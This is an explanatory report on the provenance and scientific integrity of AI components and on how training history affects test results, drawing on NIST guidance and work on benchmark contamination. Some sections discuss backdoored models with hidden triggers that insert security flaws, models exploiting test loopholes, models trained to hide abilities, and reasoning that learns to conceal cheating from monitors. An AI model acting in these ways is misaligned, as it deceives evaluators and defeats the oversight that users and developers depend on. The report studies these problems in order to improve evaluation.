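# Scientific Integrity of AI Components: Why Measuring a Model Requires Knowing How It Was Made

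## What does scientific integrity mean for an AI component?

Developers build an AI system such as a chatbot out of many parts: collections of text, software that trains a model on that text, programs that score the model's answers, the trained model itself, and software to test it. A *component* is any such part whose origin can affect the model or its test. Companies publish test results for finished models, and customers, researchers and governments act on them. How much they should rely on a result depends partly on where each component came from, who has changed it since, and whether anyone else can check. The main US framework for managing AI risk covers part of this concern under "scientific integrity", a phrase from research ethics, where it is used differently.

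### A rule for people

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, gave the US government its first common definition of scientific integrity in *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023). It defined scientific integrity as adherence to professional practices, ethical behaviour, honesty and objectivity when conducting, managing, using or communicating science. It named inclusivity, transparency and protection from inappropriate influence as hallmarks. The most pressing worry behind the definition was political interference in government scientists' work.

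The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science, adopted the definition in its own policy, though its public page, last updated in August 2025, gives only the first sentence of the definition. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which revoked the 2021 presidential memorandum behind the definition and required agencies to return to their earlier integrity policies until they wrote new ones. The order also listed nine criteria for federal science, including reproducibility, open reporting of error and freedom from conflicts of interest.

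These policies, old and new, govern people's conduct. NIST's companion definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and explicitly excludes honest error. The agency has had an integrity programme since 2011, and the cases it receives are allegations about how people behaved. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program Annual Report* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024) records one allegation between June 2022 and September 2023, which the agency dismissed as a difference of scientific opinion.

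Integrity has to mean something different for an AI component than for a researcher, because a component such as a dataset has no conduct to judge. Honest errors can also make a model's test results misleading. Suppose an engineer collects training text from the web and unknowingly includes the answers to an exam that colleagues will later use to test the model. Nobody has committed misconduct, but the exam score may overstate what the model can work out for itself. Falsification covers manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, but it also requires a person at fault.

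### MAP 2.3

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its central list of outcomes, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Subcategory MAP 2.3, under "map", covers scientific integrity together with test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Organisations that follow it identify and document what affects both, including experimental design, the system's trustworthiness, construct validation, and how they collected and selected data (including whether the data were representative and suitable or merely available).

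A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, and construct validation means checking that a test measures the quality it claims to. NIST gives "hireability", "criminality" and "lendability" as examples of constructs in the playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework. A bank cannot look up an applicant's lendability, so it builds an index from income and past repayments, which may measure something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The "reasoning ability" of a language model is also a construct.

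The playbook also addresses components more directly than MAP 2.3 does. NIST suggests that organisations trace the *lineage* of their training and test data, meaning the earlier datasets and models the data came from. It also suggests that they record how they selected, labelled and cleaned the data, write test protocols for subcomponents as well as for the whole system, and verify that independent evaluators can corroborate the results. According to NIST, data choices go wrong because teams use what is accessible when the right data are hard to find, and because a reused dataset can become detached from the setting and period in which it was created.

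MAP 4 extends the mapping of risks to every component, including third-party software and data, and MEASURE 2.1 calls for documenting test sets, metrics and testing tools. NIST's *Measure*, the playbook's chapter on that function, also lists outside inputs to monitor: training data, models developed for other contexts, reused system components, and third-party tools. myctrl.tools' *Map 2*, a third-party copy of NIST's later profile for generative AI, lists practices for determining "data origin and content lineage". All this guidance responds to a problem NIST describes in the core, which is that the people in charge of one part of the process often cannot see or control the others.

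The core of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) does not define scientific integrity, and no standard appears to define it for a component. The framework now carries a notice that it is being revised, and the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The MAP 2.3 subcategory mentions none of those topics, so it may well survive the revision, but this is a guess.

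NIST's newer work is at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST released a preliminary draft of guidance and templates for public documentation of AI, which it plans to pass to a standards body after further comment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI, which could extend NIST's logging guidance to a model's provenance and life-cycle events. These newer documents often use "super intelligence" where older ones use "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on official wording reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

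### A working meaning, and four properties

Scientific integrity has no standard definition for AI components, so we define it here. A component has scientific integrity when its identity, origin and changes are known, protected and open to checking well enough to support the claim based on it.

An AI component can have enough scientific integrity to support one claim and too little to support another. To report that a particular model answered 412 of 500 questions correctly last Tuesday, a laboratory needs to know which model, which questions and which scoring program it used. If the laboratory also wants to claim that the model can answer similar questions that it wasn't trained on, it needs to know what the training data contained.

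"Component" also has a broad meaning here. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, uses "AI component" for a part that takes in data and produces an output. The part may be one of several in a chain, and it has ordinary software around it. That definition would exclude datasets. NIST's usage in MAP 4, which includes third-party data, suits this report better because data can determine how a finished product behaves even if the product never uses them when it runs.

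People often confuse four properties of a component. "Integrity" causes the most confusion because computer-security specialists already use the word in a narrow sense. The examples below are invented.

| Property | Meaning | A component that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The component suits its purpose; data, for instance, are accurate and representative | A set of chest X-rays in which tired radiologists mislabelled one image in ten |
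| Authenticity | The component is what its label claims and comes from the maker on the label | A model that a stranger uploads under a name one letter away from a well-known laboratory's |
| Data integrity | Nobody has altered the component without authorisation, and no accident has altered it either | A copy of an answer key in which a faulty transfer changed three answers |
| Provenance | A documented origin, with a record of every change since | A folder of two million web pages with no note of the sites, the dates or the filtering |

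Any of these can be present without the others. The mislabelled X-rays may come from the hospital named on the label, unaltered since their release and with a full record of who labelled which image, and still be poor data. The stranger's model may be excellent. Engineers can check for alteration with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file, and can tie the file to its maker with a digital signature, but neither method tests whether the file's contents are correct.

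Provenance also differs from the others because it is a record about the component, and a record can be false or incomplete. Quality is not part of the working meaning of scientific integrity. A poor dataset can support a modest claim if its faults are documented, but a dataset of unknown origin, even an excellent one, may not support the claim that someone most wants to make from it.

### From raw text to a released model

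Components enter at every step of the *training pipeline*, the steps, software, data and people that turn raw data into a finished model. Levene and colleagues describe a simple version that fits most machine learning: people prepare data, an algorithm builds a statistical model from the training data, test data show how accurate the model is, and the cycle repeats. They contrast this with conventional software, where a single wrongly ordered list proves that a sorting program has a bug. An AI system's accuracy is the proportion of its decisions that are correct. A test therefore yields a statistic that depends on both the questions used and the data that shaped the model's behaviour. Large language models follow the same outline with more stages.

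*Data collection* comes first. Developers copy text from the public web with automated crawlers, license books and news archives, collect computer code, and add text generated by other models. The components are the raw datasets, the crawling software, and any model whose output is in the data. These models are easy to forget, and each has its own training pipeline.

*Filtering* turns the collected data into a training set. Programs delete duplicates and spam, small classifier models rate pages for quality, and another program may remove known test questions. Engineers then choose the proportions of web text, code and other material. The filters, classifiers, list of test questions and final mixture are all components. Two teams that start from the same crawl can end up with quite different datasets.

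In *pretraining*, the training code runs this text through the model in small pieces and adjusts the model's *weights* to make it better at predicting what comes next. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A large run takes weeks or months. Its components are the training code and its settings, the software libraries the code uses, the *checkpoints* (copies of the weights that engineers save during the run) and the final *base model*.

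A base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers written by people or generated by another model. Many organisations start at this point with a base model that somebody else trained. The base model is then one of their components, along with their own examples, and they often know little about its history.

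In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training code changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a program that compares the output with a reference answer, or a second model trained on people's preferences. The components include the tasks, the simulated environments in which the model attempts them, the graders, and the preference data used to train graders that are models.

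*Testing* uses questions and reference answers, often another grader, and a *harness*, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model tools and records the result. Settings such as the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts the tester allows also matter. Developers test checkpoints throughout training, so listing testing near the end is slightly misleading. They use the scores to decide what to change next, so a test can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data.

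At *release*, the product may differ from the output of the last training run. Developers may compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, add standing instructions before every user's request, and filter inputs and outputs. The compressed weights, instructions and filters are components too, and a score for the uncompressed model may not hold for the version customers use.

### Two precedents from measurement

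Other sciences have long had to account for both the instrument and the thing being measured. *Metrological traceability* concerns the instrument. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines a measurement result as traceable if people can relate it to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty. For example, an inspector calibrates a shop's scale against a set of weights, which a laboratory has calibrated against better ones, and so on up to a national institute that maintains the kilogram. Every link has a certificate and a stated uncertainty. If one certificate is missing, the scale may still read correctly, but nobody can justify an estimate of how large its error might be.

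An AI laboratory can copy much of this. It can document which versions of the test set, harness and grader produced a score, and report how often the grader disagrees with human markers. But it lacks the top of the chain, because there is no standard unit of reasoning ability, comparable to the kilogram, against which to calibrate a test.

*Good laboratory practice* includes rules about the thing being measured. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its rules in 1978, after inspectors had found careless and even fabricated animal studies among the safety evidence that companies submitted, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted international principles in 1981. A laboratory that tests a substance for toxicity has to characterise this *test item*, usually before the study begins. This means establishing the identity, purity and composition of each batch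 and checking that the substance stays stable. The US rules also call for documentation of how the substance was synthesised or derived, and for reserve samples from longer studies. If the bottle held the wrong compound, or the right compound with an impurity, even a carefully run study would have tested something other than the intended substance.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to record, before testing begins, exactly which weights are being tested, which training run produced them, and which data and graders that run used. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the weights without changing the name.

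Records matter more for AI than for chemicals because a chemist who distrusts a supplier's paperwork can analyse the sample to find out what is in it. Researchers can sometimes recover fragments of training text from a model, but they have no test that recovers the full list of texts, graders and edits that produced its weights.

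## Why does a test result depend on how the model was made?

Testers observe a model's answers, but readers of test results usually want to know about the model itself. From the number of law questions a model answers correctly, a reader might infer that it is good at legal reasoning or, more boldly, that it will handle their clients' contracts well.

Accurate observations can still lead to a wrong inference. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this with driverless cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, meaning each time a car left automated mode. Even if every company's count is right, a ranking by disengagement rate may not reflect safety, because the companies chose their own routes, vehicles and conditions. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators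 write an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions that link the data to the claim, before they interpret the data.

With language models, some of those assumptions concern events long before the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, imagine two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner who has only the scores cannot tell them apart. Most published results give the model's name and the score, but according to Angulo and colleagues, the score depends on at least five things: the system, the harness, the effort testers put into getting good performance out of the system (the *elicitation budget*), the kinds of task sampled, and the overlap between test and training data.

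### Four assumptions about the model's history

Any exam needs enough questions, fair marking and a suitable subject. To infer a lasting property of a language model from its answers, a tester also has to assume that:

- the test was not in the training data;
- training did not optimise against the measuring instrument;
- no behaviour depends on a cue absent from the test;
- the model tested is the model in use.

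If the training data included the test, the model may reproduce a remembered answer. Researchers call this *contamination*. To rule it out, a tester needs the history of data collection, filtering and fine-tuning, and the same history for any other model whose output went into the training data. Writing new questions and keeping them private helps, but Angulo and colleagues describe five ways answers reach a model, and a private test set prevents only one of them, the copying of the questions themselves into the training data. A private genomics test that experts wrote from published case reports still overlaps with training data that include the reports. A model can answer a forecasting question from memory if its training data run past the event. New questions may follow a template that appeared thousands of times in training, and a model with web access may look up the answers during the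 test.

Optimisation against the instrument can happen when a model is trained with a flawed grader. Suppose the grader gives higher marks to long, confident answers. Reinforcement learning with that grader will make the model's answers longer and more confident. If testers then use the same grader, or another with the same weakness, the score will rise whether or not the answers have improved. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes a related problem, in which models exploit loopholes in a test to score higher without getting better at the skill, and warns that this makes the measurement less useful for decisions about adoption. The relevant history covers the reinforcement-learning tasks, the graders, the preference data and any selection of checkpoints by test score, which is optimisation by hand.

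A cue may be missing from a test by accident. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. An attacker can also choose the cue. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary benchmarks detect sabotage fairly easily because scores fall, but subversion may not lower them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a coding model inserts security flaws only when American coding conventions occur together with, for example, a particular company's name, and the developer's internal tests never include that name. To judge how likely such subversion is, a tester needs to know who could have added or altered data, graders or weights at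 any stage, including the stages that produced a base model from another organisation.

The last assumption can fail even if the training records are perfect. A company may alter the model between the test and the sale, and an operator could serve a cheaper model under the same name. The records therefore have to cover what happens to the model after the test. Testers may also have given the model ten attempts at each task, while customers get one.

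### Three thousand trials without a failure

Testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often a model fails, and that limit depends on the same assumptions. Suppose a bank wants to know how often its assistant reveals one customer's details to another. The bank's staff run 3,000 independent test conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. Any higher rate would make that result less likely, so the staff can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

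In general, the limit is about 3/*n* for *n* trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, since the drug may still cause them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The bank should also say how thoroughly it looked, because if its grader misses half of all disclosures, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

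The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If the staff wrote their conversations from last year's call-centre records, their results apply to customers who behave like last year's. Suppose a planted behaviour appears only after a trigger found in one of every billion such conversations. In a million tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is about a million divided by a billion, or 0.1%. The staff would almost certainly see no failures, and by the rule of three they would report a failure rate below three in a million. That would be correct for ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message.

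Srivastava, in a single-author preprint, turns this into a theorem. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of real inputs that contain it, and *L* the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs whenever the trigger is absent. For at least one of the two, any estimate of risk from *m* random test inputs has an average error of at least

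(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose a safe model never fails, while an unsafe one fails whenever a trigger appears, which happens in one of every billion test inputs but in half of all real ones. Even after a million tests, the tester's estimate of the failure rate will be off by at least 12 percentage points on average, because the two models almost always produce the same test record and the tester has to give the same estimate for both.

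Testers can choose each query based on earlier answers instead of sampling at random, but Srivastava shows that this hardly helps in the worst case. If the trigger inputs have no pattern, every new query has the same small chance of hitting one. Real triggers may well have a pattern that a clever tester could guess, so the proof limits what queries can guarantee but doesn't show that searching is useless. Srivastava concludes that assurance against the worst case needs something beyond queries, such as guarantees about training, inspection of the model's internals or monitoring in use.

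Failures that have no hidden cause can also be too rare to measure. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show statistically that driverless cars are safe, because severe outcomes are rare.

### A test that barely moves a one per cent suspicion

Unlike the rule of three, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes into account how plausible a planted behaviour was before the test. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody planted a harmful behaviour in a model. Suppose also that a model with such a behaviour would pass the standard safety test 99% of the time, because the test seldom contains the trigger, and that a clean model would always pass. If the model passes, the analyst's estimate should fall only from 1% to about 0.99%.

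Suppose each of 10,000 models has a 1% chance of containing a planted behaviour, so about 100 contain one and 9,900 are clean. The test passes 99 of the 100 and all the clean ones, so 99 of the 9,999 models that pass, or 0.99%, contain a planted behaviour. A pass therefore lowers the analyst's estimate only from 1% to 0.99%. Repeating the test does not help if it doesn't include the trigger, because the models with planted behaviours will pass every time.

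Suppose instead that the analyst has a check that catches 90% of planted behaviours. It passes 10 of the 100 affected models and all 9,900 clean ones, so the probability that a passing model has a planted behaviour is about 0.1%, down from 1% before the check. A more realistic check would also raise false alarms. If it flagged 5% of clean models, the probability after a pass would still be about 0.1%, but an alarm would be hard to interpret. The check would flag 90 affected models and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of alarms would be genuine.

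The 1% comes mostly from the model's history. An analyst might reasonably say 5% for a model from an anonymous uploader, and 0.01% for one whose developer logged every dataset and all access to the training run. After a pass on the standard test, the figures would be 4.95% and 0.0099%. With a test this weak, the final probability is almost the same as the one the history justified beforehand.

An analyst also cannot assume they have a check that catches 90% of cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that works on the finished model and needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour, which would suit an analyst who doesn't know the model's history. But its evaluation used 518 groups of prompts generated by a single language model, and a handful of the groups were close to a known trigger. A detection rate measured on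 behaviours that researchers planted may not hold for a behaviour planted by an attacker who has read about the detector.

### Is behaviour enough?

People often rely on tests without knowing how the thing tested was made, which is a good objection to the stronger claim that an unverified pipeline undermines *every* later measurement of a model. Driving examiners license people without asking who taught them. Consumer organisations test washing machines without visiting the factory, and companies choose between rival AI models by trying them, although the developers publish little about how they trained them. NIST itself has begun to test models this way. In its new AI Technology Evaluation programme, developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). The data stay secret so that they are not part of any model's training set, according to NIST's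 *AITE FAQ*. And if a model proves a newly posed theorem and software confirms each step, the proof is correct whatever the model learned from.

There is also a theoretical argument for the objection. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can learn from a model's outputs on test questions that may all have been in its training data. The answer depends on how varied the inputs are in real use. Passengers using a transit agency's chatbot, for example, repeatedly ask a limited number of questions, such as the price of a monthly pass. If the chatbot has memorised the right answers, it will serve them well, and a test that left out the common questions because they appear all over the internet would be a worse test.

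Talwar makes this precise. Suppose that *k* distinct inputs cover nearly everything users will ask. An evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy from possibly memorised questions, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to *k*. With fresh questions, the number needed depends on the precision wanted, not on *k*. If no manageable list of inputs covers most of the use, as with a tutor that must handle any mathematics problem, no number of possibly memorised questions is enough, and the evaluator has to find fresh ones.

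The objection is right about a lot, but its everyday examples depend on more history than they seem to. Exam boards lock up their papers and check candidates' identity, which directly protects two of the four assumptions. Examiners also know roughly how people learn. Someone who parks neatly in three streets can probably park in a fourth, because nobody memorises just those three streets. Before giving someone access to state secrets, governments investigate their past, because a disloyal candidate would pass the interviews and aptitude tests too.

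Some manufactured goods have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled the exhaust only while the test was running. The cars passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, which can fairly be counted as a success for behavioural testing. It worked because ordinary driving was enough to reveal the behaviour. Ordinary use of a model would not reveal a trigger known only to an attacker.

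A buyer may also have little reason to care how a model gets its answers if the later work resembles the trial. The mechanism matters when the work changes, because memorised answers and worked-out answers fail under different conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that results on a finite test set do not establish with certainty which mechanism produced a behaviour, but still counts behavioural tests as essential in practice.

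### What each claim needs

The dispute is easier to settle one claim at a time. A test result supports a claim if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. Missing information about how the model was made *weakens* the measurement if the result still supports the claim but nobody can say how strongly. It *voids* the measurement for that claim if the result would have been about as likely whether or not the claim was true, in which case the test is not evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true.

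| Claim | History it needs | If that history is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved this task | None from training; only a record of which model ran, and with what help | Untouched |
| It has this general ability | Test questions, sources and templates in the training data; graders used in training; any selection of checkpoints by test score | Weakened; fresh and varied tasks restore much of it |
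| It lacks this ability | Any training that suppressed the ability or taught the model to withhold it; results from earlier checkpoints | Weakened; voided if someone may have trained the model to hide the ability |
| It will not behave badly in use | Who could alter data, graders or weights; every change since the test | Weakened for ordinary errors; voided for behaviour behind a rare trigger |
| It has readable reasoning | Whether any grader scored the reasoning, here or in a model whose output became training data | Weakened; voided if training rewarded innocent-looking reasoning |

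Inferring an ability from solved tasks is partly a statistical problem. Executive Gov reports that NIST's publication AI 800-3 separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. NIST demonstrates a statistical model for such estimates on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method can quantify the uncertainty from asking only some of the possible questions. It cannot correct for those questions having been in a model's training data, so an estimate may have a narrow margin of error and still be wrong.

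A model's history isn't enough to support this claim either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges evaluations by whether they measure the intended quality, cover all of it, and produce findings that hold in other settings. A test may fail all three criteria even if the model's history has no problems.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One success shows that the model can do something at least some of the time, but a failure may mean that the prompt was poor, that the model had too few attempts, or that fine-tuning taught it to refuse tasks that the base model could do. Testers can reduce this doubt by trying harder, provided they also report how hard they tried. In an audit of published evaluation documents, Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% reported an elicitation budget.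 This figure is rough because the people who coded the documents often disagreed about when an item applied.

Behaviour alone is least informative when the claim is that a model's reasoning is readable. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading it. A model's *monitorability* is how well someone reading this text can detect what the model is doing or intends. If a grader in training penalised any mention of cheating, the model may have learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, and its reasoning would look as clean as an honest model's.

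So the strong thesis is false as stated. A missing history doesn't affect the record of what a particular model did on a particular occasion, or the value of work that people can check for themselves. It does weaken estimates of general ability. It may weaken comparisons between rival models less. Talwar cites research on image recognition in which models scored noticeably lower on fresh images but kept largely the same order. But Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that contamination inflates scores by different amounts in models of different sizes, so the order of language models may be less stable. A missing history invalidates a smaller group of measurements, mostly clean results offered as proof that a model has no planted behaviour, hidden ability or concealed intention. Safety decisions depend most on these claims.

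A reader who cannot find out how a model was made still has to decide what to do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action is justified under each credible possibility the evidence leaves open. If a company wants a model to draft advertisements for its staff to edit, it can rely on a week's trial whether the good drafts came from skill or from memory. If it wants to give the same model unsupervised access to its payments system, one credible possibility is a trigger that no trial would include, and a successful week does not make such a trigger any less likely.

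## How much does test material in the training data change a score?

Anyone who knows which test questions were in a model's training data can calculate how much they raised its score. Suppose a test has 500 questions, 100 of which were in the training data. If the model solves 90 of those 100 and 240 of the other 400, its published score is 330 out of 500, or 66%, but its score on the unseen questions is 60%. If the two groups are equally hard, the model would have scored 60% on the whole test without the leak, 6 percentage points lower than its published score.

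The inflation is the share of questions the model saw in training multiplied by how much seeing them raised its accuracy on them: 0.2 × (90% − 60%) = 6 percentage points. The margin of error on a 500-question test is about plus or minus four points, so a six-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. It would also put the model, at 66%, ahead of one that scored 63% without having seen any of the questions.

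The calculation depends heavily on the two groups being equally hard. People copy popular exercises most, and these are often easy. If the model would have solved 80 of the 100 leaked questions anyway, its true score is 64% and the leak added only two points. If the leaked questions were hard and it would have solved 30 of them, its true score is 54% and the leak added twelve points. The published figures are the same in all three cases. To correct a score, a tester therefore has to know which questions the model saw and how it would have done on them without having seen them.

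### How test questions reach a model

The simplest way for test material to enter training data is through a web crawl. Many benchmarks consist of public material collected and republished with answers. Revision sites and forums copy exam questions, and crawlers collect the copies.

Paraphrased or translated test questions get past filters that look for the original wording. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion weights, to GPT-4's level on the benchmark.

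Synthetic data can pass test material from one model to another. If a developer asks a model that has memorised a benchmark to write practice problems, some of those problems may be close variants of the test questions. A new model trained on them then learns from the benchmark, even if the developer never downloaded it.

AI companies also buy practice tasks from outside vendors. A vendor that knows which benchmark its customer cares about has a reason to write tasks that resemble that benchmark. Neither vendors nor their customers usually publish these tasks, so it is largely unknown how closely they follow the tests.

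Finally, a model may find the answers during the test when it runs as an *agent*, with tools to search the web, open files and run commands.

Angulo and colleagues, whose five kinds of contamination came up earlier, put them in order by the remedy each one defeats.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Remedy that fails | Remedy that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording or language | None yet tried | Keep the questions private; remove copies from the training data |
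| Derivative | The document the question was written from | Keeping the questions private | Check where source documents have appeared; combine several sources in one question |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Checking the sources, which are older than the outcome | Ask about matters still unresolved when the training data end |
| Distributional | Many questions built on the same template | Writing new questions after the training data end | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare scores |
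| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Every precaution about training data | Isolate the test and read the transcript |

A translated question counts as direct contamination, because keeping the original private would have prevented it. The last row also differs from the others because whoever runs the test has to check each run. Benchmark developers can check their questions against a body of training text once, at release, but they cannot promise that somebody else's agent won't find the answers later.

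### What each detection method needs and misses

*Text overlap* is the standard method for developers, who can search their training data for runs of words or characters that also occur in the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The method finds copies but misses most reworded test material.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many *semantic duplicates* published filters miss. A semantic duplicate is a training item that poses the same task as a test question in different words, or supplies the idea needed to solve it. They searched for these in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They used software that compares texts by meaning to shortlist pairs, then had a language model judge each pair. They found semantic duplicates for every question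 in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions they used from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

Their definition is broad, though. One of the MBPP matches is a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise most programming students encounter, so training on it is more like studying the syllabus than seeing the exam in advance.

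*Canary strings* are unique, meaningless sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can discard any document containing the string, and outsiders can ask a finished model to complete it. A model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on a file containing the string. The method relies on everyone who copies the questions to copy the string too, and on every developer to filter for it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists canaries alongside encryption, hidden answers and regularly refreshed tests, and warns that keeping answers hidden is expensive and gets more fragile over time.

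*Membership tests* use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a question to judge whether the question was in its training data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several such tests on models for which they knew how often each question appeared in the training data. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, their best test ranked a question that appeared once above an unseen one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 79% for questions that appeared 16 times and almost 100% for those that appeared 64 times or more. Membership tests therefore detect heavy repetition but often miss a single copy. They also need the word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

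*Item-order tests* rely on the order of questions in a benchmark file usually being arbitrary. A model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, such a model has a 1% chance of rating the published order most probable. Wei and colleagues cite Oren and colleagues (2024) for this method, which can give outsiders something close to proof that a model was trained on the file, without access to the training data. But the test needs the model's word probabilities, and it only works if the model learned the questions in their published order, so it misses scattered copies and paraphrases.

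*Parallel tests* need only the model's answers. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school arithmetic problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Those models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. The method is laborious, and if the new questions are slightly harder than the old ones, a model that never trained on the old ones will look as if it had.

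A parallel test can also miss inflation altogether. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen. A tester who compared old questions with new ones in the same format would have found no gap in accuracy.

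### Contaminating on purpose to correct the score

A tester can use these methods to find that a score is suspect, but not to work out what it should have been. Wei and colleagues propose that developers *spike* the training data by inserting a few test questions, choosing at random which ones and how many copies. Because the choice is random, spiked and unspiked questions differ only in exposure. The developer can then learn how high a question's membership score must be to indicate that the question has probably leaked.

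Their best all-round correction combines this with a second model's estimate of how hard each question is. For every question, the corrected credit is

*P*(seen) × *P*(would solve it unseen) + (1 − *P*(seen)) × observed result,

and the corrected score is the average. In the example at the start of this section, a developer with perfect knowledge would give each of the 100 leaked questions a credit of 0.6 instead of the 90 points the model earned on them. The total would fall from 330 to 300, or 60%. If the leaked questions were hard ones, with a 30% chance of an honest solution, the total would be 270, or 54%. Simply dropping the leaked questions would give 60% in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

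To see how well this works, Wei and colleagues used pairs of models with 8 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The two models in a pair were trained identically, except that one also received questions from five benchmarks, with up to 256 copies of each question. The other model's score shows what the first would have scored without those questions. The researchers calibrated the corrections on half of the questions and drew mock tests of 500 questions from the rest. In each mock test, 30% of the questions were contaminated.

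On MMLU, when questions leaked at random in 64 or 256 copies, the uncorrected score was typically 13.1 points too high, and the combined correction reduced the error to 1.8. With a single copy, the correction raised the error slightly, from 1.8 points to 2.3. The results were mixed when difficulty influenced which questions leaked. For hard questions, the correction reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4, which is still too large for ranking models. For easy questions, which the model would have solved anyway, it raised the error from 0.5 points to 11.2. A developer who applies the correction without knowing whether hard or easy questions leaked could make the score less accurate.

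Spiking the training data with ten questions was enough to calibrate the membership test, although estimating how the model would have done on unseen questions took several hundred. Calibration on Wikipedia passages also worked well for benchmarks, so developers may not have to give up questions from every test. But the study covers only exact copies, and the method works only if the developer spikes the data before training.

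### Agents that look up the answer

None of this helps if the model finds the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that search the web at length before they answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, one agent came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On MedQA, drawn from US licensing exams, the agent had the correct answer in 8% of cases just before it opened a page with the solution and in 90% just after.

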